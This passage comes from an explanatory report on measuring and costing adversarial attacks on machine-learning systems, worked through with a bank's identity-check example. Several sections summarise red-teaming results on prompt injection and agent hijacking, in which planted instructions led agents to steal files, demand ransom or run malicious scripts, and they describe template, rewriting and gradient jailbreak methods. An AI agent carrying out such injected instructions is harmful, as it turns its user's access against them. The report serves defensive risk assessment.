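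The bank also needs to know what its suppliers have in common. Spring and colleagues recall that weaknesses in DES, an old encryption algorithm, affected every protocol that used it and every product built on those protocols. Similarly, two suppliers that built their products on the same public model may have passed on the same flaw, even though they appear in separate boxes. And if a supplier sells the same face-match model to other companies, a fraudster can find a method that works on an app with weaker limits before trying it on the bank.

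## Measuring how often attacks succeed

Once the bank has mapped its decision points, it can have testers attack the account-opening check and count how often they succeed. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated test conditions. The rate for a single system can vary widely with those conditions, so testers should choose conditions close to actual use and record them with the result.

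### The model alone or the whole system

Testing a model alone costs less than testing the product around it, but the result can differ greatly from what an attacker would experience. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's report on the model and its tests), published in July 2026, gives figures for both. In one set of tests, professional red-teamers supplied indirect prompt injection attacks against models that browse the web, with 10 attempts at each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when it reasoned at length before acting. With the product's strongest safeguards, which inspect incoming content and block dangerous actions, only one attempt succeeded (0.08%).

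Claude Cowork, the product in these tests, always inspects incoming content, but some customers use it without the part that blocks actions. Neither figure applies to that setup, and Anthropic gives no browser figures for it, so companies that use it need to run their own test.

A safeguard may also work much better in one setting than in another. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its graphical interface, inspecting incoming content lowered the attack success rate only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 7 to 8 out of 14.

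Testing a model alone can also make a system look too safe. If the bank added its two models' scores together, as in the earlier faulty rule, it would accept some forgeries that the forgery model rejects when tested alone. Its testers should therefore submit applications through the app that customers use, with the same thresholds and retry limits, and test the video call separately. The app's attack success rate is 2%, based on the earlier count of 20 successful frauds in 1,000 applications.

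### Fixed and adaptive attackers

The simplest test replays a collection of known attacks. These collections go out of date quickly because developers learn to block the attacks in them, while real attackers look for whatever works on the latest version.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how much more often attacks succeed when they are developed for a specific model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes CAISI's tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich with simulated workplaces. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and comes across planted instructions to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries them out. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security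 Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

The testers developed their attacks on one random set of user tasks and measured success on another, so the 81% does not come from attacks that suited only the tasks used in development. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about a company's system. The model dates from October 2024, so the 81% is no guide to current agents. Still, the gap between 11% and 81% is a good reason to distrust a low success rate that comes only from replayed attacks.

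Tests of defences have also understated how often attacks succeed. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the original reports had put attack success rates near zero.

An attacker described as "adaptive" may not have adapted to the model being tested. Anthropic's coding tests used an automated attacker that improves with practice, but it had practised on an earlier set of models and not on Opus 5. Because it had practised on the same 40 scenarios used in the final test, it knew them unusually well. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 and 7.03% against Opus 4.8. Some of that difference may reflect the attacker's lack of practice on Opus 5.

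Anthropic argues that its tests favour the attacker, because real attackers usually can't see the system they are targeting and risk detection each time they try. This argument is reasonable for a company's private assistant but less convincing for a product anyone can buy and experiment on at home.

A public competition brings in more kinds of attacker than one team can imitate. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They found at least one successful attack against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. Attacks that beat the most robust models are therefore the best ones for testers to keep for later use.

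### What counts as a success

For the bank, only a fraudulently opened account counts as a success. If the testers counted every forged document that passed the forgery model, they would report a success rate of 20% instead of 2%.

With generative models, the definition of failure can change the result just as much. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran each of 90 prompts 100 times on each model, with the randomness setting at zero. Another model then labelled each model's 9,000 responses. The table gives the failure rates of two of the models under three definitions.

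| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.25 |
| Also other responses where the model should have refused | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gibberish is a problem for someone who needs a reliable assistant, but it seldom helps an attacker. The first two definitions are therefore better suited to measuring attacks.

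Broadwater used the same 90 prompts in every run, so the rates describe repeated requests and not a determined attacker. For all four models, repeated runs exposed failures on some prompts that had produced none in the three runs of a benchmark-style test. The estimates settled after roughly 20 to 50 runs per prompt.

An average success rate can also mix harms of very different severity. CAISI's testers tried to make their agent do five things, from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%. The file theft seldom worked but would do great damage, while running a malicious script was both easy and dangerous. An assessor needs a separate rate for each harm to calculate expected losses.

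### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At the bank's 2% success rate per attempt, a fraudster who makes 25 attempts has about a 40% chance of opening an account. At 10% per attempt, the chance would be about 93%.

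The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is unlikely if fraudsters differ in skill. Suppose half of them never succeed and the other half succeed 4% of the time. The average is still 2% per attempt. Over 25 attempts, the skilled half each have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once and the rest have none, so the average is about 32%. Even with unlimited attempts, the average could not exceed 50%.

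Published success rates for prompt injection are also lower than the formula gives. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, and VentureBeat reports rates from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column of the table below applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

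| Model and source | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average of five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 80% in 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
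| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

These rates come from different tests, so the table can't be used to rank the models. The last two rows come from the same benchmark but should still be compared with care, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some. The attacks were a fixed set of 1,130, chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.1, whose *System Card* (2026) calls it the company's most robust model yet on this benchmark.

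Anthropic's tests on a graphical interface show why the formula can be so inaccurate. The attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all, and about 15 succeeded against Opus 5 when the model reasoned at length. At that rate, 0.54% per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in about 9 scenarios. But all the successes were in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. An assessor should find out what was different about that scenario, because a company whose work resembles it faces a much higher risk than the average suggests.

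The formula can also give too low an estimate if fraudsters learn from each rejection and so have a better chance on later attempts. To allow for both effects, testers can let each attacker continue until they succeed or reach a fixed limit, and record which attempt succeeded. They can then report the share of attackers who succeeded within 1, 10 and 25 attempts without using the formula.

They also have to decide what counts as an attempt. The bank's fraudster submits one application after another, and the bank can limit the number. With prompt injection, Anthropic points out, an attacker can put one malicious instruction on a public web page and reach every agent that reads it. The number of attempts then depends on how many agents visit the page, and limiting any one person's queries would not help.

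A success rate is of little use without the number of attempts and the setting. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment all failed, even without safeguards. That result alone could make the model seem immune to prompt injection, but the success rate for the same number of attempts on a graphical interface was 78.6%.

### The attacker's computing costs

A limit on queries treats all attempts as equally costly, but an attacker can copy some prompts from a website while others take a lot of computation to find. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measure an attack's cost in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. They estimate the number for each pass through a language model as:

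operations = 2 × parameters × tokens

The researchers add up the operations used by the target model to reply, by any second model that helps the attacker, by the model that judges the replies, and by any gradient calculations. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4.8 trillion operations to write 300 tokens.

They then plot a risk-compute curve. The horizontal axis is the average computation spent on each harmful request, and the vertical axis is the share of requests for which the attack has succeeded by that point. They also report the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate.

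The researchers tested open models with up to 8 billion parameters against three kinds of attack. The first uses ready-made templates. In the second, another model rewrites the prompt after each failure. The third uses gradients to search for effective text, which requires access to the tested model's weights. The attacker could make up to 10 queries for each request.

Against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, templates succeeded for 94% of requests within 10 queries and the gradient search for 73%. To reach a 50% success rate, the templates needed about 23 trillion operations and the gradient search about 400 trillion. The gradient search needed 20 times as much computation against this version as against the smallest one, while the templates needed only 2.8 times as much. A larger model therefore gave little protection against templates, the method that an attacker trying to save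 computation would choose.

Safety training also had mixed effects. Template attacks succeeded 83% of the time against a version of Qwen3 with extra safety training, slightly less than the 86% against the ordinary version. But the gradient search succeeded 67% of the time against the safety-trained version, compared with 36% against the ordinary one. Within a single model, the effort needed to reach a 50% success rate varied by a factor of about five between kinds of harm, and was far lower for cybercrime than for harassment. A test that covers only one method or one kind of harm could miss these differences.

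Comparing attacks by how much computation they need can make them seem harder than they are. The gradient search took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes each, which is unlikely to deter anyone. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models or attacks adapted to a particular defence, and they acknowledge that their automated judge can make mistakes. Their measure also leaves out human work. The bank's fraudster spends money on stolen documents and time practising with a mask, so the bank's testers should record hours and expenses as well as the number of applications.

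### Sampling error

The bank's 20 successes in 1,000 applications give a rate of 2%, but an auditor who repeated the test with another 1,000 would probably get a slightly different count. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. Across that range, the chance of at least one success in 25 independent attempts is between about a quarter and just over a half.

A test with no successes has an interval as well. Suppose the bank improves its models and the next 300 fraudulent applications all fail. The upper limit is the value of p at which 300 failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

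(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

This gives p of almost exactly 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a successful attack. At a rate of 1% per attempt, a fraudster who tries 25 times has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once.

The limit applies only to the kinds of attack tested. If the testers used printed masks in all 300 attempts, the bank has learned nothing about deepfakes that replace the camera feed.

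The trials also have to be independent, and attempts at the same scenario often are not. In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded when the strongest safeguards were on. If all 1,290 attempts are treated as independent, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.23% per attempt. But the attempts covered only 129 scenarios. If each scenario is treated as one trial instead, the upper limit is about 2.3% for the share of scenarios in which an attacker would succeed within 10 attempts. The second figure is safer for an assessor, but even that limit may not hold for the situations a particular company meets, because Anthropic selected the scenarios.

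Broadwater's 9,000 responses likewise came from 90 prompts. Running each prompt more often would give a better estimate for those prompts, but finding out how the models handle other requests would require more prompts.

When a test has few scenarios, differences between results can easily be due to chance. VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Those percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of the same kind used 14 scenarios. If the earlier tests also used 14, the whole improvement came from three scenarios.

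### Certified bounds and ISO/IEC 24029

A test can find only the attacks that somebody tries, whereas a certified bound is a mathematical proof that covers every change within a defined set.

The message with 7 suspicious words and 6 links scored 20 on the original spam filter. Suppose its sender can change each count by at most 2. The lowest score they can reach is 3 × 5 + 4 × 4 − 25 = 6, which is still positive, so no permitted edit gets the message into the inbox. If they can change each count by up to 3, the lowest score is −1 and the guarantee no longer holds.

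For a neural network, software can do a similar calculation layer by layer, working out the range of values each layer could produce. These ranges tend to become wider than necessary, so the software may fail to certify a safe input. Exact methods avoid this problem but can take too long on large networks. Randomised smoothing instead classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Its guarantee normally holds with a stated level of confidence and applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the owner has to deploy that version to benefit.

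The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which provide proofs. An organisation can use Part 2 to specify what it wants to prove, for example that no change of up to two brightness levels per pixel alters the model's decision on a given image. The organisation still has to decide whether real attackers would stay within that limit.

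*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) gives upper and lower limits on the probability that a support vector regression model will fail on a new case, which a proof about one image cannot provide. Here the model predicts a range, such as the lowest and highest likely price of a house, and it fails if any permitted change to the case would put it outside that range. The method calculates the limits from the training data alone, without a separate test set.

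To derive their limits, Campi and colleagues assume that the training examples and later cases are independent draws from the same distribution, that the attacker's changes stay within the set the user specified, and that the true values for any given input don't cluster on single points. They don't need to know the distribution, which makes the method widely usable, and they extend it to a broader family of optimisation methods. But the first assumption is hard to defend for fraud, because fraudsters choose whom to impersonate and change their choices when a tactic stops working.

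A certificate for the bank's face-match model would cover small changes to the pixels of a selfie. A fraudster with a good mask changes far more, and one who uses the video call avoids the model altogether. The certificate would also apply only to the version the bank had analysed, so the bank would have to repeat the analysis after retraining the model or changing how the app resizes pictures.

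## Calculating operational risk from test results

The bank's tests gave an attack success rate of 2% for its app. Operational risk is the harm to be expected from attacks over a stated period of use, so the bank also has to estimate how many attempts that period will bring and what each success will cost. For one attack path, the calculation is:

expected loss = attempts × success rate along the path × (loss per success − amount recovered)

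Suppose fraudsters make 5,000 attempts a year through the app. Each fraudulent account leads to an average loss of $5,000, of which the bank recovers $1,000 by freezing money before it leaves, so the net loss is $4,000 per account. At a success rate of 2%, the bank should expect 100 fraudulent accounts and a loss of $400,000 a year. If every application that passes the face match also passes the forgery model, the success rate is 10%, and the bank should expect 500 fraudulent accounts and a loss of $2 million a year.

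This multiplication works even if the attempts aren't independent. If a few skilled fraudsters are behind most of the successes, the expected total is still the number of attempts times the average rate. With independent attempts and a 2% success rate, the bank would usually see between 80 and 120 successes in a given year, or $320,000 to $480,000 in losses. If the successes come in bursts, the range is wider.

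### Where the inputs come from

The number of attempts is usually the hardest input to find. The bank can estimate it by adding the applications it rejected as fraudulent to the accounts it later found to be fraudulent, but this total includes some genuine customers with bad photographs and omits undetected fraud. The bank also has to count attempts in the same unit as the success rate. A fraudster who applies 25 times makes 25 attempts, so a bank that counted people but used a success rate per application would underestimate its losses.

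The success rate comes from testing, and its earlier confidence interval of 1.2% to 3.1% gives an expected loss of $240,000 to $620,000. That range allows only for sampling error. The error can be larger if the testers' mix of attacks differs from the real one. In the earlier example, skilled fraudsters made a fifth of the test applications and got 24% of them past both models, compared with 0.25% for unskilled fraudsters. The average success rate was 5%, which would mean an expected loss of $1 million. If skilled fraudsters make two fifths of the real attempts, the average success rate against the same models is 9.75% and the expected loss is $1.95 million.

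The loss per success should come from the bank's accounts, but these may leave a lot out. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) separates an attack's immediate impact from its longer-term cost, which includes repairs, lost business and customers who leave. It lists fines under both, so an assessor should take care to count them only once. The $4,000 also leaves out the harm to the person whose name the fraudster used, who may spend months clearing up their credit record. An assessment that covers harm to people outside the bank needs a separate line for this, measured in hours or number of people affected if money doesn't fit.

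Suppose the bank thinks its count of attempts could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, and its net loss per account by a factor of 1.5. Multiplying the three lowest values gives about $80,000 a year, and multiplying the three highest gives almost $1.9 million. But all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. A spreadsheet can draw a random value for each input, multiply them and repeat this thousands of times. If the errors are independent, and each input is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low, 95% of the results will lie between about $150,000 and $1 million, a range that represents what the bank knows more fairly than the single figure of $400,000.

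### A method that other fraudsters can reuse

So far the calculation assumes that next year's fraudsters will resemble the ones in the test. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody finds a method that works 80% of the time, perhaps a reliable way to replace the camera feed with a deepfake. They sell it, and the buyers use it 20,000 times before the bank discovers it. The resulting 16,000 fraudulent accounts would cost the bank $64 million. Multiplying that loss by the 5% chance adds $3.2 million to the expected yearly loss.

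| Source of loss | Calculation | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempts, 2% succeed | 5,000 × 0.02 × $4,000 | $400,000 |
| Ordinary attempts, 10% succeed | 5,000 × 0.10 × $4,000 | $2 million |
| Reusable method, discovered after 20,000 uses | 0.05 × 20,000 × 0.80 × $4,000 | $3.2 million |
| Reusable method, discovered after 1,000 uses | 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.80 × $4,000 | $160,000 |

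Discovering the method after 1,000 uses instead of 20,000 saves an expected $3.04 million a year. Halving the ordinary success rate from 2% to 1% saves $200,000, about a fifteenth as much. A bank that looked only at its test results would probably spend its money on lowering the success rate.

With ordinary attempts at 2% and late discovery, the total expected annual loss is $3.6 million. The bank would lose about $400,000 in 19 years out of 20 and more than $64 million in the other. The directors need to see the loss in a bad year as well as the expected loss, because a bank that could easily pay $3.6 million every year might not survive the bad one. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such year is about 40%.

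The 5% and the 20,000 are judgements that no test of the app could have produced, and the result is very sensitive to them. At 1% the method adds $640,000 a year, and at 10% it adds $6.4 million. The $4,000 may also be wrong, since staff who have to deal with thousands of fraudulent accounts at once will probably freeze less of the money in time.

### General procedures and the trouble with scores

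Organisations assessed security risks long before they used machine learning, and two general procedures are still in wide use. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) explains how to prepare an assessment, conduct it, communicate the results and keep them up to date. Its appendices cover threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood, impact and the resulting risk.

The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* explains that the guide's "overall likelihood" combines the likelihood that somebody attacks with the likelihood that an attack does harm. For the bank, these correspond to the number of attempts and the success rate. The institute promotes a rival method, so its criticisms of NIST should be read with some caution, but this distinction is useful whichever method is used.

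NIST does not require any particular technique or level of detail for risk assessments. It warns that they are "often not precise instruments of measurement" and reflect the quality of the data and the skill of the assessors.

The international equivalent is ISO/IEC 27005, whose current edition is *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). That edition introduced risk scenarios, which are sequences or combinations of events leading from an initial cause to an unwanted consequence. The reusable method fits one such scenario, which starts when a fraudster discovers the method and ends with the bank's losses. According to PECB's *ISO/IEC 27005:2022 main changes and implications*, an assessor can work from events, which suits a broad view of the threats, or from assets and their vulnerabilities, which suits detailed operational scenarios. The edition also allows semiquantitative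 analysis, in addition to qualitative and quantitative analysis.

Both documents leave the figures to the organisation, and many organisations use scores instead. A typical scheme rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Suppose the bank gives a likelihood of 1 to anything with less than a 10% chance of happening in a year and 5 to anything almost certain. It scores impact by the size of the loss, with 1 for less than $100,000, 2 for up to $1 million, 3 for up to $10 million, 4 for up to $100 million and 5 for anything more.

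| | Ordinary fraud at 2% | Reusable method, 20,000 uses | Reusable method, 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss if it happens | $400,000 | $64 million | $3.2 million |
| Impact score | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Product of the scores | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Expected yearly loss | $400,000 | $3.2 million | $160,000 |

Ordinary fraud scores two and a half times as high as the reusable method, although its expected loss is an eighth as large. Discovering the method early cuts its expected loss by 95% but lowers its score only from 4 to 3.

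These scores are only ordinal, which means that they put things in order without showing how far apart they are. Here, an impact of 4 is about a hundred times as bad as an impact of 2, not twice as bad. The bank could just as legitimately number its impact levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Ordinary fraud would then score 50 and the reusable method 1,000, which reverses their order without any change in the facts, so the scores are a poor basis for a budget.

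Scores are still useful for a first sort of risks, especially when nobody has any data. An assessor who attaches a range of probabilities or dollars to each level, as this bank did, can multiply values from those ranges instead of the scores with little extra work.

### Methods designed for machine learning

Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate risk specifically for machine learning. The earlier ones are now mainly of historical interest, but they show which parts of the calculation are easy to leave out.

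Breier and colleagues score how well an organisation has implemented its safeguards, weight the scores by the importance of its tasks and assets, and total them separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The scores can reveal a missing safeguard, but they cannot be converted into a loss because a good score for access control doesn't indicate how many attackers will get in.

Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, came closer to the bank's calculation. The team, from the Berlin company neurocat and Volkswagen, tests a model in several scenarios, estimates the average damage in each, and calls these figures key risk indicators. The overall risk is their weighted average:

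risk = w₁ × damage₁ + w₂ × damage₂ + …

The weights reflect how likely each scenario is and add up to 1. One of the team's examples is a self-driving car in a city with regular fog and rain, where there is a 0.1% chance that somebody has tampered with a street sign. They add that counting errors is a bad way to measure damage, because missing a pedestrian on the road matters more than missing one elsewhere.

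A condition with a small weight can still account for most of the total risk. Suppose somebody has tampered with the sign in 0.1% of pictures, and the average damage per picture is $50 in those cases and 1 cent in ordinary conditions. The overall risk is 0.999 × $0.01 + 0.001 × $50, or about 6 cents per picture, of which tampering accounts for 5. The 0.1% weight therefore affects the result more than anything measured in ordinary traffic, and the user has to supply it.

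In their case study, Schwerdtner and colleagues compared 20 neural networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, under noise, simulated weather and attacks. They measured damage as the probability that the predicted class changed, so the study tried out the risk calculation without estimating how much harm any error would cause.

Three years later, Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, also from neurocat, defined operational risk as the probability of damage times its cost. They divide the probability into two parts:

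P(damage) = P(attack succeeds) × P(nobody detects it, given that it succeeds)

To estimate the probability of damage, testers run several attacks on each input and keep the smallest change that makes the model fail, assuming that people are less likely to notice smaller changes. They then look up the chance that a change of that size goes unnoticed, and average these chances over all the inputs. For example, suppose the smallest successful changes to three of four pictures have a 90%, a 60% and a 20% chance of going unnoticed. No attack works on the fourth, so it counts as 0. The estimated probability of damage is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0) / 4, or 42.5%.

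This avoids choosing a size above which detection is certain. In the experiment, which used four CIFAR-10 models and 200 pictures, the choice of limit changed the ranking. With a limit of 2 brightness levels out of 255, attacks succeeded on 16% of pictures against one model and 20% against another. With a limit of 8 levels, the order reversed, and attacks succeeded on 48% and 42%. The new measure gave these two models nearly equal scores, 0.44 and 0.43, and gave the best model 0.33.

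The 0.33 can be used to compare models, but it is not a one-in-three chance of damage, because the researchers had no human detectors and used the average sensitivity of the four models instead. They also treat the cost of damage as constant and don't estimate how often attacks will occur. The bank could use their method to choose between two face-match models, but it would still need its own figures for the number of attacks and the cost of damage (the 5,000 and $4,000).

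FRAME, the framework by Shapira and colleagues, covers more of the inputs. Its questionnaire asks the owner about the system and a particular kind of attacker, as well as the severity of different harms. For each type of attack, FRAME then combines three inputs:

- Feasibility: whether this attacker has what the attack requires, such as access to training data. FRAME multiplies the scores for all the requirements, so one impossible requirement rules the attack out.
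- Success rate: an average from published experiments, with more weight on those that resemble the owner's system.
- Impact: the severity of the harms that the attack can cause.

FRAME multiplies feasibility by success rate to get a likelihood. It does this separately for digital and physical attacks, combines the two as alternative routes, multiplies by impact and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 10. For a system that ranks product reviews, the highest score was 5.98, for an attacker who keeps rewriting a review and checking its position in the list. A figure in the paper matches the scores to the wrong attacks, so the paper's text is more reliable.

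Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems, including an email malware classifier and a satellite communication system. The developers said whether they agreed with the five attacks FRAME ranked highest, and three specialists discussed the results and marked them together. They gave an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. The marks are encouraging, but the developers and specialists had already seen FRAME's answers when they judged them. A stronger test would have had the specialists rank the attacks before seeing FRAME's rankings, or compared the rankings with later attacks.

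The success rates should also be treated with caution because a language model extracted them from papers, and when the researchers checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy was 80%. Even a correctly extracted rate comes from a laboratory experiment, often one in which the attacker knew a lot about the model.

FRAME's printed formula for impact also appears to be wrong. It multiplies together one minus each severity score, so a single harm with a severity of 0.9 gives an impact of 0.1, while one with a severity of 0.2 gives 0.8. In the text, impact rises with severity, so the intended formula is probably 1 minus this product. Anyone who programs FRAME from the paper should correct this first.

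FRAME also puts feasibility on a logarithmic scale and stretches it so that the most feasible attack on the list gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0. Three attacks with feasibilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 would score almost exactly 1, 0.5 and 0. The second is a tenth as feasible as the first but gets half its score. Adding a new attack to the list can also change the scores of the others. A FRAME score of 6 therefore doesn't mean twice the risk of a 3, and it can't be compared with a 6 for another system.

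The adjustment for safeguards has a similar fault. To show the effect of retraining a model on adversarial examples, FRAME multiplies the old score by the success rate after retraining. The old score already includes the success rate before retraining, so the formula overstates the safeguard's benefit. If retraining cuts the rate from 60% to 30%, a score of 6 should fall to 3, but FRAME's formula gives 1.8.

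For a system with several models, Shapira and colleagues suggest filling in the questionnaire for each model and merging the lists. The bank would get one ranking for its forgery model and another for its face match, but no information about applications that pass both. FRAME is a reasonable way for a team without specialists to decide which attacks to test first, but the team would still need a calculation like the bank's to estimate the loss.

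### When a robust model is worth paying for

A bank that knows its expected loss can compare it with the price of a safeguard, such as a robust model, which is trained so that altered inputs rarely fool it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most organisations should not start with robust models, because these cost more to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

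Their argument depends on a break-even calculation. Suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate on inputs that aren't attacks, 1% of its inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. Its overall accuracy is then 0.95 × 99%, or 94.05%. Suppose also that a robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors are equally serious, the robust model is worthwhile only if its accuracy is above 94.05%, less than 0.95 percentage points below the ordinary model's 95%. This is before counting the extra cost of training.

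This result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, which Raff and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A borrower approved by mistake may still repay the loan, whereas a fraudster moves the money abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the same calculation makes the robust model worthwhile until its accuracy falls to about 86.3%.

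Raff and colleagues also argue that cheaper safeguards can make attacks rarer. A company might require a credit card to sign up, add hand-written rules, or retrain its model often enough that attacks stop working. In one of their cases, which is similar to the bank's, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key, which would have helped more than a better face model.

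Attackers also have easier options than fooling a machine-learning model. Someone who wants to falsify a cancer diagnosis could alter the scan, but anyone with enough access to the hospital's computers to do that could change the patient's record instead.

Raff and colleagues also recommend random audits, in which people carefully check a sample of the model's decisions. The bank can use one to check the whole calculation. Suppose it opens 12,000 accounts a year and investigates 300 of them at random without finding a fraud. By the rule used earlier for tests with no successes, at most about 1% of its accounts are fraudulent, which is 120 accounts and $480,000 a year. That is compatible with a success rate of 2% but not with 10%, which would have put 12 or 13 frauds in the sample. The audit doesn't require an estimate of the number of attempts, but it misses any fraud that deceives the investigators.

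The evidence that attacks are rare is weaker than the rest of the argument. Raff and colleagues assigned the likelihoods in their main table by their own judgement. They took most of their real cases from MITRE's collection and left out those in which people attacked without using algorithms, such as the poisoning of Tay. That filter is sensible for a study of algorithmic attacks, but a bank loses the same amount whether or not the fraudster used an algorithm. Their cases also predate the widespread use of agents, which anyone can attack by sending an email.

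Raff and colleagues make exceptions for financial institutions, including this bank, which face constant attacks because the rewards are high; for governments, which face other states with enormous resources; and for suppliers of models, which can expose all their customers at once. For all three, they recommend assessing every model, making the riskiest ones robust, and changing the surrounding process. A robust model may also be the only good option when attackers can take the product home and study it, as they could with Cylance's malware detector. Raff and colleagues expect the case for robustness to grow even for other companies, because attackers will turn to the model once ordinary security has closed the easier routes.

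### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to all these calculations is that attackers adapt, so their behavior has no stable probability. A bank can estimate next year's fires from past fires because fires don't adapt to its defenses, but fraudsters do. If the app becomes harder to fool, they may switch to the video call, and if somebody finds a weakness, thousands may exploit it within a week. On this view, last year's figure of "5,000 attempts at 2%" can't be used to predict future attacks.

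The objection is valid for single figures that people keep using for years. Klemenc and Trittenbach prove that their estimator is unbiased, but the proof holds for a fixed set of attacks by someone without access to the detector. They note that an attacker with access would aim to evade the detector directly and would not need to keep changes small. Better statistics would not solve this problem, because the quantity being estimated changes.

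One reply is to estimate the attacker's costs instead of likelihood. Suppose each application costs a fraudster $60 in stolen documents and time, and a success brings in the $4,000 that the bank fails to recover. At a success rate of 2%, an attempt brings in $80 on average, a profit of $20. Below 1.5%, fraud through the app loses money. Cutting the rate to 1% might therefore save the bank nearly the whole $400,000 rather than half, although some of the fraudsters would move to other routes. At 10%, an attempt brings in $400, so more fraudsters would come and the earlier figure of $2 million is probably too low. The number of attempts and the success rate are linked, so an assessor who changes one should reconsider the other.

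Attack costs are easier to investigate than attackers' intentions because testers can record what they spent. But an argument based on cost fails for attackers who don't want money, and it is weak for reusable methods. If a method costs $10,000 to develop and buyers use it 20,000 times, the development cost is 50 cents per attempt, so the high initial cost gives little protection.

Scenarios deal with that case better. The bank can calculate that a reusable method would cost it $64 million if discovered late and $3.2 million if discovered early, without knowing how likely such a method is. Suppose a system that ensures early discovery costs $500,000 a year. It saves $60.8 million in a year when the method appears, so it pays for itself if the yearly chance is above 500,000 / 60,800,000, or about 0.8%. The bank then only has to decide whether the chance is above or below 0.8%, which is much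 easier than defending the 5% estimate when the attacker adapts.

Ranges help for the same reason. If the bank's fraud specialists put the chance between 1% and 10%, their estimates differ by up to a factor of ten, but the bank should buy the system at any of them. If their range is 0.1% to 10%, the calculation doesn't settle whether to buy, and the directors have to decide how much they would pay to avoid a possible $64 million loss.

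## Monitoring the system and revising the risk estimate

Discovering a reusable method early would save the bank millions of dollars, but only if somebody could spot the method in the bank's records. The bank can also use these records to correct its estimates of the number of attempts and the success rate, which it had to make before it had much experience of real fraudsters.

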